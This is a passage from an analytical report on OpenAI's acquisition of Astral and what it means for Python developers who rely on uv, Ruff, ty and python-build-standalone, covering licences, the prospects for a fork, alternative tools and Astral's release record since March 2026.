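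Unlike the workflow argument, this reason explains why OpenAI would buy Astral rather than just copy its code, which it could do without permission. Copying the code would not give OpenAI the experience of the people who wrote it. The plan to move the whole team into Codex also fits this reason. OpenAI mentioned Astral's "engineering expertise" alongside its tools, and Willison found the message slightly confusing because it left unclear which mattered more. He expected both to matter, but warned from experience that a purchase of a product and its team can later become a purchase of the team alone.

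That had not happened by December. uv reached version 0.11.0 in March, and Astral released version 0.12.0 on 28 July (*Release 0.12.0*, 2026). Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, reported version 0.13.0 in October. That version made Python 3.15 the default download and improved support for Windows on ARM computers. Both changes benefit Python developers whether or not they use Codex.

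The work on ty was more substantial. On the test cases that Python's typing community maintains for type checkers, the December 2025 beta of ty wrongly reported errors in 224 places and missed errors in 405 places. By version 1.0, Marsh reports, those figures had fallen to 14 and 13. The older checker mypy had 190 and 109. Marsh calls the tests an imperfect guide to accuracy on real programs, but a team that had largely moved to other work would have struggled to make that much progress.

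Some of Astral's engineers may still have moved to other work. Neither company has published how the team divides its time, and winding down pyx would have freed the people who worked on it. So far, the releases rule out a purchase for talent alone, but they are consistent with OpenAI buying Astral mainly for its talent while also keeping the tools going.

### A dependency, as Bun was for Anthropic?

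A company sometimes buys a supplier to keep software it relies on well maintained, as Anthropic did when it bought Bun in December 2025. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and includes a package manager similar to uv. It was already a core component of Claude Code, so if Bun's developers had run out of money or lost interest, Anthropic would have had to repair or replace part of its own product.

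The purchase seems to have worked out well for Anthropic. Willison wrote that Claude Code's performance had improved significantly by March thanks to Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, although Willison gave no measurements. Bun also remained useful to other people. Nesbitt lists version 1.4.3 among the releases of early October 2026, ten months after the purchase. That version avoids some unnecessary downloads when a developer installs libraries.

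OpenAI depended less on Astral than Anthropic did on Bun. Claude Code needs Bun to run, but Codex's terminal program is a Rust application and can work on a JavaScript project without any of Astral's tools. Improving Bun can therefore help every Claude Code user, while improving uv helps only Codex users who write Python.

OpenAI depends on Astral in other ways. Codex often recommends uv and Ruff, as Ong and Vikati found, so its advice would get worse if the tools were no longer maintained. OpenAI also writes a lot of Python. Marsh reports that ty is now the company's default type checker and covers many millions of lines of code. After the switch, the median check ran 24 times as fast and peak memory use fell by 73%. But ty was still in beta when OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, and Marsh does not say when the switch happened. OpenAI's reliance on ty may therefore be a result of the purchase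 rather than a reason for it.

The permissive licences also reduced the risk, because OpenAI could have maintained its own copies of the tools if Astral had failed. It would still have needed engineers who understood the code, so if OpenAI wanted to secure a dependency, that was partly a reason to hire Astral's team.

The Pierre deal is closer to Anthropic's purchase of Bun, because OpenAI was buying the maker of parts already in its product. As OpenAI noted in November, the Codex app already used two of Pierre's libraries, Trees for browsing files and Diffs for showing which lines have changed. Those libraries are also open source, and OpenAI promised to keep them that way.

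### Rivalry with Claude Code

OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2025 improving their models' coding, and by March 2026 their agents were competing for the same customers. Willison estimated that subscriptions costing $200 a month added up to billions of dollars a year for companies that badly needed the money. Swagath presents the Astral deal as partly a response to this competition. The deal came a little over three months after Anthropic bought Bun.

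The pressure had increased by the time of the Ona deal in June. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public that week, days after Anthropic did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud*. Both companies wanted large businesses to trust their agents with important systems. A company preparing to go public also benefits from showing investors a growing product with a clear plan.

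Competition explains why OpenAI was in a hurry to improve Codex, but not why it chose Astral. OpenAI may have wanted to keep Astral away from Anthropic, which had already bought one maker of developer tools. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic or anyone else made an offer for Astral.

Willison raised the more troubling possibility that OpenAI might use its ownership of uv as leverage against Anthropic. For example, OpenAI could give Codex new uv features before other agents get them. There is no sign that it has done so, and `uv check`, which Astral introduced in October, is open to every agent.

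## Can Python developers rely on tools owned by OpenAI?

Python developers can reasonably keep relying on uv, Ruff and ty for now. Astral has continued to release new versions since March, and the tools' licences let others continue developing them if Astral stops. But a replacement for uv would need skilled maintainers as well as code. uv also depends on Astral's prebuilt copies of Python, which python.org, the language's official site, does not yet offer in the same form.

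### How many people depend on the tools

Willison cited 126 million downloads of uv over about a month before the announcement. According to Marsh, ty had 49.6 million downloads in October 2026, up from 1.7 million a year earlier.

Both figures count downloads from PyPI, and automated tests inflate them. Suppose a project tests every proposed change on four combinations of operating system and Python version, and each test starts on a clean machine that has to download uv. With ten changes a day, the project would generate 1,200 downloads in 30 days, even if only three people worked on it. About 105,000 such projects would account for all 126 million downloads. The count also misses people who install uv with its own installation script, which doesn't get the program from PyPI.

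Marsh reports a November audit that avoids this problem by surveying projects, specifically the 25,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI. Of the repositories that used a type checker, 11.6% used ty. Among those created in the past year, 22.6% used ty and 62.9% used mypy.

Losing uv would cause more trouble than losing ty or Ruff. A program still runs if its developer stops checking it with ty and Ruff, but a team that uses uv to install Python and every library would need a replacement before it could set up a new computer.

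### What OpenAI and Astral promised

OpenAI said in March that it planned to support Astral's open-source products after the deal closed. In Astral's announcement, Marsh promised to keep building the tools in the open for the wider Python community and to explore ways for them to work more seamlessly with Codex. Willison quotes Douglas Creager, an Astral engineer, who promised the same effort and care as before but said no one could guarantee how decisions might change years later.

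None of these statements is a contract with users. They set no minimum period, staffing level or number of releases, and they don't rule out features that work only in Codex. GitHub's guarantee for GPT-5.3-Codex was firmer because it gave customers an end date to plan around.

In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a thread on Python's official discussion forum, one person offered to help fund a fork, while others trusted Astral's team and wanted to wait. In a well-liked post, someone questioned whether Python should depend on tools from companies that "can just be bought", and raised the same concern about GitHub.

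Astral's ownership of the tools also carried risks before the sale. Willison notes that Python developers had long worried about one venture-backed start-up controlling such an important tool. OpenAI's money reduces the danger that Astral will run out of funds, but the sale gives control of the tools to a company with other priorities.

### What the licences allow

Users can choose either the MIT or the Apache 2.0 licence for uv, while Ruff and ty use the MIT licence. Both licences permit commercial use, as long as anyone who redistributes the code keeps the required notices. OpenAI could publish future versions under stricter terms, but people could still use, repair and share the versions they already had. Creager described the worst case as "fork and move on", meaning other developers could continue the project from a copy.

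The licences cover uv's code but not its name or its PyPI page. A fork would need a new name, and users would have to change the scripts that install uv. The permissive terms also let OpenAI build a modified version of uv into Codex without publishing its changes.

Customers of pyx, Astral's paid package registry, had less protection because they couldn't fork a service that runs on someone else's servers. If Cloudsmith's report of pyx's closure is right, they have to move to another registry.

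### Could the community take over uv?

In August 2024, the Python developer Armin Ronacher called uv a "very forkable and maintainable thing", according to Willison. Ronacher had built Rye, an earlier tool that Astral took over and effectively merged with uv. He thought that even if Astral closed or did something "incredibly dodgy" with the licence, Python users would be better off than before uv existed. But uv was only six months old then, and anyone who forked it now would have far more features to maintain.

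After the OpenAI announcement, a participant in the forum thread estimated how many people outside Astral could maintain uv. GitHub listed 536 contributors, but many had contributed only once, and some had not changed any Rust code. Only 57 accounts had made at least five commits (recorded changes). Removing two bots, Anthropic's Claude, and nine public members of Astral's GitHub organisation left at most 45 plausible maintainers.

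Even 45 is a generous count, because some of these people may have worked for Astral without showing it on their profiles, and five small changes don't prove that someone can maintain a package manager or has time to do so. But companies that depend on uv could also pay experienced Rust engineers who had never worked on it, and a few full-time maintainers might achieve more than 45 volunteers.

Other participants pointed to forks that had succeeded, including OpenTofu, which split from the infrastructure tool Terraform, and pygame-ce, which continues a Python library for making games. OpenVox, a more recent community fork of the server-management program Puppet, shows that a community can take over urgent security work as well as new features. Nesbitt reports that updates to open-source Puppet have ended, but that the group behind OpenVox fixed three critical security flaws in its version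 in November.

These examples don't show that uv would be easy to fork. OpenTofu had support from companies whose products depended on Terraform, and a uv fork would probably need similar backing. Another forum participant argued that if forking were a realistic substitute, OpenAI would have forked the tools instead of paying for Astral. But OpenAI also wanted Astral's engineers for Codex, so the purchase doesn't prove that forking is unrealistic, though it does show how important those engineers are.

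Even users who want no new features would need a fork's maintainers to respond quickly to security problems. In October 2026, anyone could recover the private keys behind eight certificates from eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. An attacker with one of those keys might have been able to impersonate a site that uv trusted. Nesbitt reports that Astral updated the certificates inside uv, then updated the copies of Python that uv installs. A month later, Astral fixed a flaw that let a specially made ZIP file install different contents under uv than under pip, Python's standard installer.

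In March, another post in the forum thread concluded that nobody needed to fork uv yet, because Astral was paying for much more development than a fork could attract. That is a good reason to stay with Astral's version while the team remains mostly intact. It also means a fork would struggle to win users until Astral's version became noticeably worse.

### Switching to another tool

Developers could also leave uv without forking it. pip and project managers such as Hatch, Poetry and PDM already do much of the same work. In the forum thread, a developer working on pip listed improvements that would help it catch up, including a cache shared between projects, a better way to choose compatible versions, and installation from Python's standard lockfile.

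pip's developers can copy these ideas but can't simply add uv's Rust code. They distribute pip as a single package that has to work on every platform, so they would need to write the features again in Python. Some participants thought this was mainly a question of money and time. uv had improved quickly because Astral paid people to work on it full-time.

Shared standards make switching tools easier. One participant said almost every project he worked on supported `uv run` with almost no uv-specific settings, because the projects listed their development tools in a standard format. A project that uses `tool.uv.sources`, a uv setting for where to find particular libraries, would need more changes. Developers who want to be able to switch later can use standard settings where possible and occasionally check that the project also installs with pip.

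The Python community also elected its first Packaging Council this autumn, according to Real Python's *Python 3.15 Gets a Surprise RC3 and Other Python News* (2026). The council could help tools agree on more of these standards.

Moving to a community project would replace one risk with another. pip-tools, which helps pip users lock their dependencies, had to move to another organization because Jazzband, the group it had belonged to for nine years, was shutting down. Nesbitt reports that pip-tools made its first release in November under the Python Packaging Authority, the group that maintains pip.

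### How OpenAI's ownership could cause problems

The licences would help more with some problems than with others.

| Risk | Example | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | OpenAI ends work on uv | Keep the last version, start a fork or switch tools |
| Neglect | Releases continue, but serious bugs remain for months | Submit repairs, or fork if Astral doesn't accept them |
| Priorities tilted towards Codex | Engineers work on features for agents before problems that affect people | Build the missing features themselves |
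| Leverage against rivals | A new uv feature works only in Codex | Extend the open version, but without access to OpenAI's private code |

Closure would be the most dramatic outcome, but it would give users a clear reason to organise a fork. Neglect would be harder to respond to. If Astral took six months to fix a bug that affected only some users, those users might want a fork while everyone else stayed with Astral's version. The fork would then have too few maintainers to compete.

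OpenAI's dispute with the code editor Cursor makes it more plausible that OpenAI could use its ownership of Python tools as leverage. After SpaceX bought Cursor in August, OpenAI said it intended to wind down its contract to supply models to the editor, and proposed 12 November as the end date. It later extended access temporarily, according to Ardan Labs' *AI Acquisitions* (2026).

OpenAI has much less power over people who use uv than over people who use its models. It can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't stop Claude Code from running a copy of uv already on a developer's computer. It could still gain an advantage by testing new versions of uv only with Codex.

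### The copies of Python that uv installs

uv can install Python itself as well as libraries, and this creates a less visible dependence on Astral. Python's core developers mainly publish source code, which other people turn into a working program for each system. Larson (2026), in *macOS and Python (Python Language Summit 2026)*, explains that python.org also provides installers for Windows and macOS. The macOS installer supports only one location for the whole computer, so it doesn't suit a tool that keeps several copies of Python in folders of its own.

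Copying an ordinary Python installation to another computer may not work either. On Linux and macOS, a normal build contains fixed folder paths and depends on certain system libraries. If the other computer stores files elsewhere or lacks one of those libraries, Python may fail to run.

The open-source project python-build-standalone solves this. It includes the necessary libraries in Python and changes the fixed paths to ones relative to Python's own folder, so people can unpack the result almost anywhere. According to the project's *Running Distributions*, uv downloads one of these builds by default when it can't find a suitable Python on the computer.

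Gregory Szorc created the project. Astral began helping him in March 2024 and took over in December, when the builds had more than 70 million downloads (Astral, 2024). Other tools, including pipx and Hatch, also used them. According to Nesbitt, the JavaScript package manager pnpm added a feature in September 2026 that downloads them for Python projects. A developer who switches from uv to one of these tools may therefore still depend on Astral for Python.

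Others could build the same files from the public code, but it would take a lot of work. In 2024 the project produced 947 files for every change, to cover different Python versions, computers and build options. One participant in the forum thread said it would be "a real problem" for a single company to own such an important source of Python, especially one with OpenAI's public image.

Python's core developers were working on an alternative before the sale. In October 2025, one of them, Brett Cannon, started a project to offer prebuilt, movable copies of Python from python.org. His slides, *Pre-built binaries*, listed a lower risk to the community "if something were to happen to Astral" as one benefit. Astral supported the project and wanted to contribute its changes to Python's official build process.

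Cannon reviewed those changes in January 2026. In March, he said in the forum thread that he had paused the work while waiting for Astral to submit the changes to the main Python project. He had also finished drafting a PEP, a formal proposal for a change to Python, and planned to return to the prebuilt copies after publishing it.

Cannon had started five months before the purchase, although Green (2026), in *The Python Community's Institutional Response to the Astral Acquisition Has Begun*, took this post as Python's official answer to it. Cannon also mentioned the PEP only as something to finish first, while Green assumed it would set out the plan for the prebuilt copies.

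The official project was still far from finished. Ecosyste.ms' *Repository for discussing/planning prebuilt binaries of CPython*, a snapshot from spring 2026, shows only about 26 kilobytes of material and no changes for five months. In late September, Larson still described source code as the main product of a Python release and listed uv among the projects that build their own copies. There is no sign that python.org has since begun offering a full replacement.

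Putting official builds on python.org would remove OpenAI's control, but it would also require enough maintainers to produce and repair them. Ned Deily, who looks after the macOS installers, said at the summit that he had done this alone for periods that were "too long".

### The record since March

Astral has kept updating its tools so far. It released uv 0.13.0 in early October and, according to Nesbitt, reached 0.13.10 by 28 November, which is ten updates in about seven weeks. Some added features, not just fixes. Version 0.13.9, for example, introduced early support for PEP 832, which lets a small file direct tools to a project's environment in another folder.

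Ruff changed more noticeably for existing users. In July, Westbrook (2026) announced in *Ruff v0.16.0* that Ruff would apply 413 rules by default, up from 59. Over the years, Astral had added hundreds of rules, including some that catch serious errors, without turning them on by default. The larger set may help an agent find mistakes, but it may also give a person who only wanted to upgrade a long list of new warnings. Anyone can restore the old rules with one setting, so the change is not good evidence that Astral now puts Codex first.

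`uv check` doesn't favour Codex either, since any agent can run it. Sklenka wrote in October that each Astral tool should remain useful on its own and work with tools from other developers. That is encouraging, although Astral could build closer links to Codex later without breaking that promise.

Astral has announced no change to the tools' licences, and there is no sign of a widely used fork. One person in the forum thread copied uv's repository within days of the announcement but hadn't yet figured out how to build the program. A fork needs regular releases and users, not just a copy of the code. The lack of a widely used fork suggests most developers don't yet think OpenAI's ownership justifies the effort.

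Marsh, Westbrook and Sklenka were all writing for Astral months after the announcement, but neither company has said how many engineers have left. If Astral began accepting far fewer outside contributions, fewer people outside the company would know the code well enough to maintain a fork, even if new versions continued to appear. Repeating the forum's March count would help show whether that was happening.

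OpenAI has also sponsored open-source maintainers outside Astral, and by mid-June Marsh had announced more than $160,000 in sponsorships. The money could make a real difference to a volunteer, but the total would pay for perhaps one full-time engineer for a year, far less than it would cost to replace Astral's team.
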